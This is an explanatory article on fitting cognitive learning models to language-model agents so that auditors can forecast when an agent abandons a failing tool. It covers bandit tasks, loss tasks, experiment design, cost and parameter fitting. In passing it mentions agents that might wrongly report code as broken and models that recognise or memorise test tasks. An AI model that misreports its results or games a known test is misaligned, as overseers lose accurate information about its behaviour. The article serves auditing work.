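# Fitting cognitive models to language-model agents to audit how they learn from feedback

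## Learning dispositions, and the simple models used to describe them

Cognitive modelling is a method from psychology for describing how a person or an animal learns from experience. The researcher gives the subject a simple choice many times, records each choice and its result, and then searches for the settings of a small mathematical model that best reproduce the record. These settings describe how the subject learns, for instance how far one bad result lowers the subject's expectations. In the last few years, researchers have begun to treat large language models as subjects. An auditor, meaning anyone who tests an AI system before others rely on it, could use the fitted settings to forecast how the system will adapt when its results change.

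Suppose a coding agent can run a project's tests with either a dedicated test tool or a shell command. Both work, and the agent mostly uses the test tool. Then the tool starts to fail, only occasionally at first. If the agent switches after one failure, it will abandon a good tool whenever a connection breaks, but if it waits for ten, it will waste time and money and may report that the code is broken when only the tool is. Before anyone deploys the agent, the auditor wants to know how soon it will switch.

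Experiments with failing tools suggest that agents differ a good deal in how they respond to errors. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave openly available language models a tool error of the kind that usually clears by itself, so the right move was to repeat the call. Five of six models did so in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Some agents have the opposite habit of persisting with one tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into multi-step tasks and found that agents then made at least three consecutive calls to one tool in up to 22.2% of trials, though they seldom repeated a call with exactly the same arguments. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) comes closest to the auditor's case. It tested coding agents that had an editor and a shell, with a fault that lasted two calls. The agent running the model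 Terra escalated the problem instead of carrying on in nine of the 15 runs where the editor failed first, and in none of the 87 where the shell did. Which tool fails first depends on what the agent did earlier, so the editor failure may not be what caused the agent to escalate.

### What an agent learns, and how it learns

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes a tool call, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole history back for the model's next action. The harness also supplies the instructions, the tools and any memory. Woo and colleagues point out that when a tool fails, the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history.

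The language model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed between calls, so any change in behaviour comes from the longer text that the model now reads. Researchers call this in-context learning. A run is one complete pass of an agent through a task, starting with an empty history. When the run ends, the agent loses whatever it had found out about the test tool unless the harness saved a note of it. However, the way the agent turns results into choices may persist from run to run. For example, it may tend to give up on a tool quickly, or to keep trying it after failures. A stable tendency of this sort is a learning disposition.

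*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity (the paper's word for a disposition), which is what it "tends" to do. Two agents may run the tests from the shell equally well when told to, while one switches to it after a single failure and the other after eight. A benchmark that instructs both to use the shell will not detect this difference.

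Dispositions also differ from capabilities in that they can be too strong or too weak, whereas more of a capability does no harm. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, a reckless one tries for the $500, and one somewhere between them takes the 50% chance of $30, which is the best bet. The same applies to learning speed. Learning quickly from failure helps when a tool has broken permanently but causes problems when the tool fails only briefly, so an auditor can't report a learning speed as good or bad without specifying the conditions the agent will meet.

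The disposition also belongs to the whole agent, including its harness. In *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent's behaviour arises from the language model together with its memory, planning and tools, and so can't be inferred from the language model alone. The tool-error experiments by Woo and colleagues support this. They gave the models the same guidance about an error and changed only how it was delivered. When they removed the failed call from the history, Llama models were bad at deciding whether to stop, which Woo and colleagues call a "severe stopping failure". The models avoided that failure when the failed call was kept and the same guidance was put in a new user turn. An auditor therefore can't assume that measurements of an agent in one harness apply to it in another.

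A tendency is probabilistic. When Kraishan ran the same tasks twice with no fault, the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An auditor can at most forecast the chance that the agent switches at each point, and can't promise that it will switch at the third failure.

### The two-armed bandit and the Rescorla–Wagner model

Error messages, deadlines and half-finished files make the coding agent hard to study directly. Psychologists simplify the problem to a bandit task, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options and must learn their rewards by trying them. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The two-armed version has two machines, X and Y. Each gives a reward of 1 with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know, and 0 otherwise. For the coding agent, X is the test tool, Y is the shell, 1 is a success and 0 is a failure.

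This simplification leaves out a lot of information. A coding agent that reads a permission error can infer at once that repeating the call is useless, while a bandit player has only its past wins and losses to go on. But the bandit player's choices are easier to interpret, because every change of choice must come from the results, from habit or from chance.

The standard description of learning in such a task is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which dates from 1972. It gives each option a value Q, the reward that the player expects from it. After each choice the value of the chosen option changes by this rule:

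Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward received, Q is the reward expected, and the difference r − Q is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the prediction error that is added to Q. When α is 0 the player never learns, and when α is 1 Q becomes equal to the latest reward, so earlier rewards have no effect.

Writing the rule out over two trials shows what it amounts to:

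Q after two trials = (1 − α)² × starting value + α(1 − α) × first reward + α × second reward

The value is a weighted average in which older results count for less. At α = 0.4, after two results, the latest has a weight of 0.40, the one before it 0.24, and the starting expectation the remaining 0.36. Since a language model has the whole history available at every step, it is perhaps more natural to read α as how steeply a past result's influence falls with age.

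A second rule, the softmax, turns values into choices. For two options it is

P(X) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_X − Q_Y)))

where P(X) is the probability of choosing X and β is the inverse temperature, which expresses how strictly choices follow the learned values. At β = 0 the player tosses a coin. If X leads Y by 0.2, the chance of choosing X is 0.55 at β = 1, 0.73 at β = 5 and 0.98 at β = 20. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, a standard beginner's guide, note that a choice of the lower-valued option may be a mistake or may be exploration; the equation treats both alike. Despite its name, β is also a different thing from the sampling temperature that a developer sets when a language model generates text.

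A player may learn at different speeds from good news and bad news, and this is the distinction that matters most for the failing tool. The model then has two learning rates, α+ for positive prediction errors and α− for negative ones. The difference α+ − α− is the optimism bias.

A two-trial example shows how much this can change. Both options start at Q = 0.5, and β = 5. The agent chooses X twice and gets 1, then 0. With α+ = 0.6 and α− = 0.2, the first reward produces a prediction error of 0.5, and Q_X rises by 0.6 × 0.5 to 0.80. The second produces an error of −0.8, and Q_X falls by 0.2 × 0.8 to 0.64. The value of Y is still 0.5, so X leads by 0.14 and the chance of choosing X again is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), about 0.67. Other rates give other answers from the same two results:

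| α+ | α− | Q_X after the 1 | Q_X after the 0 | Chance of choosing X again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Even the agent with equal rates slightly disfavors X after one success and one failure, because the failure is more recent.

The same arithmetic gives a first answer about the test tool. Suppose the agent values the tool at 0.9 and the shell at 0.5. Each failure multiplies the tool's value by 1 − α−. At α− = 0.6, a single failure lowers it to 0.36, making the shell the likelier choice. At α− = 0.2 this takes three failures, and at α− = 0.1 it takes six. An optimistic learner gets stuck using a tool that fails intermittently. If the tool works once just after its value has dropped below the shell's, an agent with α+ = 0.6 and α− = 0.2 raises the value to 0.78, and it takes three more failures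 to make the shell the likelier choice again. With the rates exchanged, the value rises only from 0.36 to 0.49, and the shell remains the likelier choice.

### From psychiatry to language models

The practice of describing a person by such numbers comes from psychiatry. Two patients may make equally poor decisions for different reasons, and a score for how well they decide will not show those reasons. *Computational psychiatry* tries to find them by fitting models to behaviour. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* describes the field's aim as inferring the hidden causes of things clinicians can measure, such as symptoms and responses. The set of fitted numbers for one person is called that person's computational phenotype. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of pathological anxiety as an example of what this approach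 can add. Clinicians already knew that anxiety disturbs decisions, and the fitted parameters linked it to a stronger aversion to risk but not to a stronger aversion to losses. Clinical research also uses separate learning rates for good and bad results. For example, *Association of Environmental Uncertainty With Altered Decision-making and Learning Mechanisms* fitted a reward rate and a punishment rate to the choices of young people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

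A phenotype may not be stable over time. Schurr and colleagues had 90 people do seven tasks every week for twelve weeks and checked how well each person's parameters agreed from one week to the next. Agreement ranged from about 0.5 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and half of the parameters fell in the range the study classed as poor to moderate. Practice and mood accounted for some of the drift. A language model with fixed weights carries no practice from one run to the next, but prompt wording and harness design could cause similar drift.

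Researchers began running language models through experiments designed for people, and *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) adopted the word "phenotype" along with the experiments. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted the model with two learning rates to Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, playing slot machines described in text. They found α+ = 0.87 and α− = 0.10, a larger optimism bias than human players show. If the coding agent had the same learning rates, it would need the six failures calculated above. But results from slot machines and a long-superseded language model are very weak evidence about a coding agent of 2026.

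### Summary, forecast and mechanism

An auditor who has fitted a learning model to an agent's choices can claim, in increasing order of strength, that the model summarises those choices, predicts new ones, or describes the mechanism that produced the choices. Papers in this field do not always distinguish between these claims.

The summary claim is about choices already on record. It holds if the learning model, with its few parameters, reproduces the main features of those choices better than rival models do. Schubert and colleagues support the claim by comparing models. The version with two learning rates beat the version with one, with an average posterior probability of 0.93. This is good evidence against a single learning rate, but not against explanations left out of the comparison. Wilson and Collins accept as legitimate a model that "succinctly summarizes, but perhaps does not explain"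 the data.

The coding agent's auditor needs to forecast its behaviour, and a model that summarises past behaviour very well can still forecast badly. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, fitted the Rescorla–Wagner model to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek in two versions of one game. Typical learning rates lay between 0.09 and 0.22 when both options paid off a quarter of the time, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one option paid off three quarters of the time. The ranges overlap, but an auditor who used the first set of rates to forecast the second game would have tended to expect slower learning than occurred, even though only the payoffs had changed. In more encouraging work from a neighbouring field, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated propensities such as risk aversion on one set of questions and could predict behaviour on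 tasks they had held back. However, they had deliberately pushed the language models towards each propensity, and their questions gave the models no results to learn from, so the finding shows that tendencies can carry over to new tasks but not whether learning rates do.

The mechanism claim is that something inside the agent computes values and corrects them using prediction errors. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) comes close to this claim when it offers its fitted models as an "interpretable, mechanistic account" of in-context learning. Wang and colleagues' position is less clear. They defend cognitive models as useful even where language models and brains share no structure, which requires only that the cognitive models predict well. Yet they also write that their fit revealed the "underlying strategies" of the language models. Almost all their estimates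 of β were 5, the highest value they allowed. They interpret this as a sign of truly rigid choice, but concede in their plans for future work that it might instead mean the learning model is the wrong one.

That concession seems right. Wilson and Collins describe a rival model called a choice kernel, in which the player ignores rewards and tends to repeat whatever it has chosen most in the recent past. Once such a player settled on X, it would stay there and could look much like a slow learner with a high β. A good fit to the record may not tell the two apart. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) has a similar case from perception. Its model of a simple visual judgement matches the standard statistical description in both describing and predicting the data, and also gives an account of the steps by which the subject decides. If two models match that closely, the choices give no reason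 to believe that the subject follows those steps.

The auditor of the coding agent needs more than a summary of its behavior, but does not strictly need to know the mechanism behind it. If the agent behaves as though it had an α− of 0.2, in the harness and on the kind of task it will meet in use, the auditor can estimate when it will drop the test tool without knowing the mechanism. Knowing it would, however, let the auditor work out which changes of tool, prompt or task would make the estimate wrong, instead of having to find them by testing.

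## Choosing a task and collecting the agent's choices

To forecast when the coding agent will give up on its test tool, an auditor most needs a good estimate of α−, the learning rate after bad news. A badly chosen game can't provide one, because if one option wins every time, the agent soon has no bad news to learn from. If the lowest reward is 0, the auditor also can't see how the agent reacts to an actual loss. The auditor therefore first decides which disposition to measure, then looks for a game in which agents that differ in that disposition would choose differently.

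### Tasks for learning rates and exploration

Researchers usually estimate α+ and α− from a set of two-armed bandits played in mixed order. Coda-Forno and colleagues and Schubert and colleagues adapted the same version from an experiment on people. The agent visits four casinos 24 times each, in random order, and each casino has two slot machines. In one casino both machines pay out a quarter of the time, and in another both pay out three quarters of the time. In the other two, one machine pays out three quarters of the time and the other a quarter. At every visit the agent reads the rules, one line for each past visit (which machine, in which casino, and what it paid), and a question about which of two machines to play next.

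The agent gets about 18 wins and 6 failures in the generous casino, and about 6 wins and 18 failures in the poor one, so there are outcomes for both learning rates to act on. The casinos with two equal machines are perhaps the most informative. An agent with equal learning rates has little reason to settle on either machine, while an optimistic one tends to stay with whichever machine won early. An agent that follows a choice kernel, repeating its past choices regardless of outcome, would also stay.

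The horizon task measures exploration. An agent explores in a directed way when it picks an option because it knows little about that option, and at random when its choices become noisier. Both are hard to distinguish from mistakes in an ordinary bandit task. In Coda-Forno and colleagues' version, the agent first reads the results of four choices made for it, for example 15 and 11 dollars from machine J and 37 and 28 from machine F. It then makes either one choice or six. With one choice left, new information is of no use, so an agent that picks J has made a mistake. With six left, trying J again may provide useful information. An agent that explores will therefore behave differently in the long game. The analysis uses only the first free choice, when the agent has seen only the four given results.

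The task separates directed from random exploration by varying how often the agent has seen each machine. In some games it has seen each machine twice, and in others it has seen one machine once and the other three times. Exploration is directed if the agent favours the machine it has seen only once, and does so more when six choices remain than when one does. When the agent has seen both machines equally often, neither is more informative, so exploration is random if the difference in past rewards influences the choice less with six choices left than with one. Coda-Forno and colleagues estimate both by regressing the first free choice on the reward difference, the horizon, and the product of reward difference and horizon. Directed exploration is the coefficient of the horizon in the games with unequal information, and random exploration is the coefficient of the product in the games with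 equal information. The coding agent faces a similar trade-off, because trying out the shell is more useful at the start of a long session than just before the last test.

### Tasks for reactions to loss

In the Iowa gambling task, the agent can lose money as well as win it. It draws cards from four decks, and every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties are large enough that they lose money in the long run, while C and D make money. Penalties are more frequent in A than in B, and in C than in D. Since C and D are equally good on average, a preference between them shows how the agent reacts to the frequency of losses rather than their total. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave 80 rounds of this game to five language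 models and 120 people. The learning model they fitted has a separate parameter, λ, for how heavily a loss weighs against a gain. It also uses α for sensitivity to the size of outcomes, whereas α in the Rescorla–Wagner model is the learning rate.

The Wisconsin card sorting task may be a closer match for the failing test tool. The agent matches each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether the match was correct. It has to work out the rule, which then changes without notice. In Li and colleagues' version, this happens after eight correct answers in a row. The fitted punishment sensitivity describes how strongly the agent moves away from a rule after "incorrect", so it's a different quantity from λ, although both concern bad outcomes.

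In card sorting, feedback can be ambiguous. If the agent matches three red stars to one red star and is told "correct", the rule could be colour or shape. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) keeps this ambiguity, so the agent has to combine feedback over several turns. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) removes it by using cards that share at most one property with each of the four options. Each answer then points to a single rule, which is better for estimating how the agent reacts to one piece of feedback. Definitions of error also differ, so an auditor can't compare the counts directly. Li and colleagues count an error as perseverative when the agent keeps to the old rule after a change, whereas *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* counts every return to a rule that feedback has already excluded.

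### CogBench as a model battery

Coda-Forno and colleagues combined seven experiments into CogBench in 2024 and ran it on 35 language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many variants of LLaMA 2. Newer systems have replaced these models, but the design is still a good template. Each experiment is a text prompt, and the program adds the model's past choices and their results to it.

| Experiment | What the model does | Behavioural measures | Runs per model |
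|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Judges which urn a ball came from | Weight on prior belief; weight on new evidence | 100 |
| Horizon task | Chooses once or six times after four given results | Directed exploration; random exploration | 100 |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between machines that swap roles, and rates its confidence | Meta-cognition (how well confidence tracks accuracy) | 10 |
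| Instrumental learning | Plays the four casinos in mixed order | Learning rate; optimism bias | 10 |
| Two-step task | Chooses a planet, then an alien to trade with | Use of a model of the task in planning | 100 |
| Temporal discounting | Chooses between sooner and later sums of money | Preference for immediate gains | 1 |
| Balloon task | Inflates a balloon for points until it stops or the balloon bursts | Risk-taking | 10 |

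Only four of the ten measures, those from the horizon task and the casinos, describe learning from feedback or exploration in the way an auditor of the coding agent needs. None measures sensitivity to punishment, so the auditor would have to add the Iowa task or card sorting. Coda-Forno and colleagues also concede that although psychologists had shown that these tasks predict what people do elsewhere, nobody had yet shown the same for language models.

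### Setting up the game

A cover story gives the agent a context for its choices. Li and colleagues tried up to 19 variants of each task on GPT-4o, including economic and medical stories, rescaled scores and different sampling temperatures, and found its behaviour "qualitatively unchanged". Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, found that describing the same tools in two ways did change behaviour. In a cloud-storage task, the agent running GPT-5.5 called all five tool groups on each turn when they were presented as parts of one service, but only 1.15 on average when they were presented as rival providers. These results are probably compatible, because Li and colleagues kept the choice itself the same, while Ye's descriptions had different implications for whether one tool could replace another. An auditor can likely change the story's setting, for example from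 casinos to planets, with little risk, but should state plainly that the options are alternatives.

The instructions should also leave the agent to decide how to learn. The prompt for CogBench's restless bandit tells the model to think carefully, "remembering that exploration of both machines is required for optimal rewards", so a model that explores is partly following instructions. Such instructions can have a large effect. When Ye told agents to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's average score for staying with the reliable tools rose from 0.14 to 0.86, though the score of a smaller model, MiMo-V2.5, barely changed.

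Labels and their order matter because language models often favour an option before they have learned anything. In the bandits run by Wang and colleagues, the options were always labelled X and Y, and the models almost always began with X. Early wins then kept them choosing it. Because X always came first, nobody can tell whether the models preferred the letter or the position. Schubert and colleagues drew random letters, excluding U and I because they carry meaning, and shuffled the order. If the order stays fixed within a run, a preference for the first position looks like a preference for one machine. If the order changes at every trial, the same preference looks like noise and lowers the estimate of β. Shuffling at every trial and recording the order lets the auditor measure the position preference and account for it.

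Feedback can cover only the chosen option or both options. Schubert and colleagues ran a second game in which half the blocks also reported what the other machine would have paid. The model again learned more from good news than bad about the machine it chose, but it learned more from bad news than good about the other machine. In blocks that mixed in another player's choices, it learned roughly equally from that player's wins and losses. The coding agent sees only the result of the tool it called, so a task with feedback on only the chosen option matches its situation more closely.

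Wang and colleagues limited the model's answer to a single token, the unit of text that a language model produces, usually a word or part of one. Coda-Forno and colleagues did the same. This takes little compute and makes answers hard to misread. But an agent that reasons before each action in use may learn differently when it can't. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared five models with and without step-by-step reasoning, though they didn't test its effect on learning rates. Asking the models to reason improved the accuracy of their probability judgements by 9% and raised their use of planning in the two-step task by 65%. Some models ignored the word limit and a few became erratic, which makes answers harder to extract. To forecast how the coding agent will learn, the auditor should let it reason as it will in use, and keep one-token answers for a low-compute comparison.

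Memory determines which past results the agent can learn from. *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received no history, the full history, the last six records, the six most similar records, or summaries of past events. Averaged over the tasks, memory made choices more predictable, which would appear as a higher β in a softmax fit. A short memory can also make a task unsuitable. In the four-casino task, the last six visits include on average only one and a half to any given casino. Even in a single bandit, a player with α = 0.1 puts 53% of the weight on its starting expectation and results more than six plays old, so an agent with a six-record memory could hardly learn that slowly from its own record. The auditor should use the memory that the deployed agent will have and choose a game that fits it.

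The deployed sampling temperature is nearly always the right one to use. At temperature zero, which CogBench uses, the model's responses are meant to be deterministic, so runs differ only through random payoffs, labels and order. If the auditor fixes those as well, more runs add almost nothing. High temperatures can lower performance. In Wang and colleagues' uneven bandit, Gemini's average reward over 100 trials fell from 74 at temperature zero to 50 at a temperature of 2.0 with no cut-off on unlikely tokens. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, which made up about 2% of all answers. Two invalid answers in 100 trials can directly reduce the total by only about two rewards, so most of the drop must have another cause, probably the far noisier choices.

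The auditor should decide in advance how to handle invalid answers. Wang and colleagues scored them as failures with a reward of 0. This adds failures to the history that no option produced, which could distort α−. Cao and colleagues ended the run at the first invalid action and excluded failed runs from the analysis, which avoids false data but may leave only the runs in which the agent behaved better. The auditor could also repeat the question without adding the invalid answer to the history, and report how often this happened.

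Agents with tools can also break the assumption of one choice per trial. In Ye's test, when a group of tools that had never worked before became the reliable one, GPT-5.5 called several groups at once, so it still completed 87% of turns even though only a quarter of its calls went to the working group. A two-option learning model cannot represent such a turn, so the auditor must either allow only one call per turn or decide beforehand which call counts as the choice.

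Published studies have used 10 runs per model (CogBench's casinos), 16 (Ye's main experiment), 50 (Schubert and colleagues' main experiment) and 200 per condition (Wang and colleagues). Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an average over 200 runs is about 4.5 times as precise as one over 10. More runs improve precision only for the agent tested, because repeated runs of a model are not separate individuals.

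### When the agent already knows the game

Psychologists have written about the Iowa task and card sorting for decades, so a language model has probably been trained on descriptions of both. It may have memorized that C and D are the good decks in the Iowa task. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording the instructions, changing the payoffs and rotating the order of the options. Rotating the order does not help if the letter C still marks a good deck. Their models found the good decks sooner than people did, which could reflect either fast learning or memorization. The first few draws can help distinguish the two. An agent that has not yet seen any penalties has no reason to prefer C or D, so an early preference for them suggests memorization. It also helps to run a version in which the traditionally bad decks are the good ones.

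Coda-Forno and colleagues rely on random payoffs and labels in most of CogBench to protect against remembered answers, but a model can still use a remembered strategy. If it recognises a bandit, it may apply a textbook rule, such as staying after a win and switching after a loss, that it would never apply to a broken test tool. To prevent this, the auditor also has to disguise the game.

Ye did this with card sorting. His agent worked through scheduling requests with three groups of five calendar tools. The tools in all three groups were described as doing the same job, but only one group worked at any time, and the reliable group changed after turns 15, 40 and 65 of a 90-turn session. The tools' names and descriptions didn't indicate which group was working. Ye continued each session from a shared beginning in several ways: an earlier group became reliable again, a new group did, or nothing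 changed. The unchanged branch is an important control because an agent may switch tools even when none has failed. Ye also checked the transcripts for signs that the agents suspected a test. This design is the closest one here to the coding agent's situation, but its several calls per turn make a model harder to fit.

Two card-sorting studies show how much results depend on the version of the task. In Li and colleagues' 64-round game, four of the five models beat the human players. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used 102 trials in 30 wordings and found that every model scored well below human accuracy and did not improve as it spent longer under the same rule. An auditor would be overconfident to treat either result as a fact about language models in general.

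### Choosing the payoffs

Most studies copy their reward probabilities from earlier ones. Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition*, showed how to compute better ones. They score a design d, here a set of reward probabilities, by how much it is expected to reveal about the parameters θ:

U(d) = average of log [ p(θ | y, d) / p(θ) ]

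Here y is a record of choices and rewards, p(θ) is the researcher's belief about the parameters before the experiment, and p(θ | y, d) is that belief afterwards. If the record doesn't change the belief, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. To estimate the score, Valentin and colleagues draw parameters at random, use them in the learning model to simulate the game, and train a neural network on the simulated records. A search procedure then tries other reward probabilities and keeps those that score best.

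For a three-armed bandit in blocks of 30 trials, the best designs used extreme reward probabilities. To estimate the parameters of a player that tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss, the search chose options that either always gave a reward or never did. To tell three rival models apart, it chose reward probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6 in one block and 1, 1 and 0 in another. Valentin and colleagues report "considerably improved parameter recovery" over the usual moderate probabilities, and show it in plots of the estimates. All the data were simulated, so the size of the gain for a real agent is unknown.

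An auditor shouldn't copy these probabilities to measure α+ and α−. If an option always gives a reward, a Rescorla–Wagner learner that starts at 0.5 with α+ = 0.4 has a prediction error of only 0.04 after five rewards, and it never has a negative one. The auditor can use the same method, but has to run it with the learning model that will later be fitted and with plausible parameters for the agent.

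### What it costs

Wang and colleagues' design of 200 runs with 100 trials each needs 20,000 calls for one condition. The prompt grows by a line after every trial. At about 15 tokens a line, plus about 100 tokens of instructions, it averages around 850 tokens, so the 20,000 calls use about 17 million input tokens. The costs below are calculated from assumed prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which an auditor should replace with the provider's current prices.

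| Set-up for 20,000 choices | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answers | 17 million | negligible | $34 |
| 500 tokens of reasoning per choice, then discarded | 17 million | 10 million | $134 |
| The same reasoning, kept in the history | 512 million | 10 million | $1,124 |
| Full history in an agent harness, 35,000 tokens per prompt | 700 million | not counted | $1,400 |

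The last row uses the prompt length that Cao and colleagues measured for agents with a full history, averaged over 23 tasks. Sending the history costs far more than the reasoning, unless the provider discounts text it has already processed. Doubling the trials per run to 200 doubles the calls and nearly doubles the average prompt, which raises the cost from $34 to about $128, while doubling the number of runs only doubles the cost.

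The total cost also grows with the number of conditions. Wang and colleagues tested three models with two sets of payoffs and four sampling settings. Those 24 conditions would cost about $816 at these prices, even with one-token answers. A pilot of ten runs with reasoning costs less than $7 and is enough to reveal a strong preference for the first option or frequent invalid answers before the auditor pays for the remaining runs.

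## Fitting the model to the choices

After the game, the auditor has a list of choices and rewards for each run. Fitting means searching for the values of α+, α− and β that make those choices most likely under the learning model. The search takes seconds or minutes on a laptop. The harder decisions are how to combine the runs and which other models to fit to the same data.

### The likelihood, worked by hand

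The likelihood of a parameter setting is the product of the probabilities that the learning model, at that setting, gives to the choices the agent actually made:

L = P(choice 1) × P(choice 2, given trial 1) × P(choice 3, given trials 1 and 2) × …

The rewards contribute no probabilities of their own, because they come from the game and not from the agent.

Suppose the agent chooses X three times and gets rewards of 1, 0 and 0. It then switches to Y, gets 1, and chooses Y again. Both options start at Q = 0.5, and β = 5. The table compares an optimistic setting (α+ = 0.6, α− = 0.2) with a pessimistic one (α+ = 0.2, α− = 0.6). Each row shows the values just before a choice and the probability of that choice.

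| Choice | Reward | Optimistic: Q_X, Q_Y | Probability | Pessimistic: Q_X, Q_Y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 |
| X | 0 | 0.80, 0.50 | 0.818 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.622 |
| X | 0 | 0.64, 0.50 | 0.668 | 0.24, 0.50 | 0.214 |
| Y | 1 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.485 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.883 |
| Y | not needed | 0.51, 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.926 |
| **Product** | | | **0.107** | | **0.054** |

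The five choices are only about twice as likely under the optimistic setting as under the pessimistic one, which is a very small difference. Most of it comes from the third choice, where the agent stayed with X after a failure. If the agent had switched to Y instead, the pessimistic setting would have had the higher likelihood after three choices, 0.245 to 0.136. Choosing by coin toss gives a likelihood of 0.031, so these five choices barely show that the agent learns at all.

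The auditor adds the logarithms of the probabilities because a computer may round the product of many small numbers to zero, as Wilson and Collins point out. The two log-likelihoods here are −2.23 and −2.91. Differences between log-likelihoods add up over runs, so ten independent runs that each favoured the optimistic setting by this amount would together favour it by about 860 to 1. Near-copies made at temperature zero with the same payoffs and labels would not count as independent runs.

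If β is also free, five choices barely constrain the parameters. At α+ = 1 and α− = 0.4, the agent chose the higher-valued option on every trial after the first. The likelihood therefore rises towards its maximum of 0.5 as β grows, and the search raises β as high as the software allows. The rates α+ = 0.1 and α− = 0.07 fit the choices equally well, but they give an optimism bias of 0.03 instead of 0.6.

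### Combining the runs

The simplest method is to fit each run separately by maximum likelihood. This requires no assumptions about how runs resemble one another, but the runs must be long, and the agent must try both options and see both kinds of result. Language-model runs often don't meet these conditions. When each option gave a reward a quarter of the time, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Gemini chose only one option after the first few trials in about two thirds of runs. Such runs constrain α− only weakly, so their estimates tend to fall at the edges of the permitted range, and averaging them gives little useful information.

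The auditor can instead fit one set of parameters to all the runs together, resetting the learned values at the start of each run. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* does this, pooling 30 runs for each combination of language model, task and prompt. Pooling suits an agent better than it suits a group of people, because every run comes from the same weights. But it misleads if the runs still differ in kind. Xie (2026) gives an example with simulated players in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*. Half of the players repeated their last choice 92.5% of the time and half only 2.5%, and in one condition the players who switched more happened to earn more. In the pooled data, high rewards therefore seemed to make players switch, although within each group the rate of switching was the same whatever the reward.

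The auditor can also stabilise the estimates by adding a prior, which specifies how plausible each setting was before the data came in. The auditor multiplies the prior by the likelihood and either picks the setting with the highest product or reports the whole resulting distribution, called the posterior. A prior that rated the pessimistic setting three times as plausible would reverse the result of the five choices above, putting the pessimistic setting ahead by about 1.5 to 1. After ten such runs, the same prior would make no practical difference. Priors can therefore help with short records, but they can also largely determine those estimates. The auditor should refit with a different prior to see whether the estimate changes.

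A flat prior with an upper limit is also an assumption. Nearly all of Wang and colleagues' estimates of β reached the cap of 5. Wilson and Collins call an estimate at a boundary "often, but not always, a red flag", and simple arithmetic suggests that this cap was too low. In the game where both options won a quarter of the time, a learner that had tried only X would value it at about 0.25 on average and Y at 0, if a win counts as 1. At β = 5, it would choose X about 78% of the time. DeepSeek at temperature zero left its option after only 3% of failures and almost never after a win, which would take a β of about 14. The 2024 study that pooled 30 runs estimated an average β of 20 during training, also with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. The choices may well have been rigid, but a learning model with β capped at 5 can't capture how rigid, and the cap may also have distorted its learning rates.

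Hierarchical Bayesian fitting, the method Wang and colleagues used, sits between separate and pooled fits. Each run has its own α and β, but the model assumes that these come from a group distribution, and it estimates the group's average and spread at the same time. This pulls each run's estimate towards the group average, most strongly when the run itself contains little information. If everything is roughly bell-shaped, the result is

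estimate = group average + w × (run's own estimate − group average), with w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation between runs and the error is the standard error of the run's own estimate. Take a group average of 0.3, a spread of 0.1 and a run that on its own gives α− = 0.8. If that run's error is 0.3, w is 0.1 and the estimate becomes 0.35. If its error is only 0.05, w is 0.8 and the estimate stays at 0.70.

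The method needs enough runs to estimate the spread between them, and it uses sampling software whose output the auditor has to check for convergence. It gives credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the parameter with a stated probability if the model and priors are right. It is probably the best choice for most audits. But it can hide the rare run in which the agent abandons a tool at once, because the fit treats a short, unusual run as noise and pulls its estimate towards the average. The fit will also understate the difference between two different agents if the auditor puts them into one group.

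### Searching for the best setting

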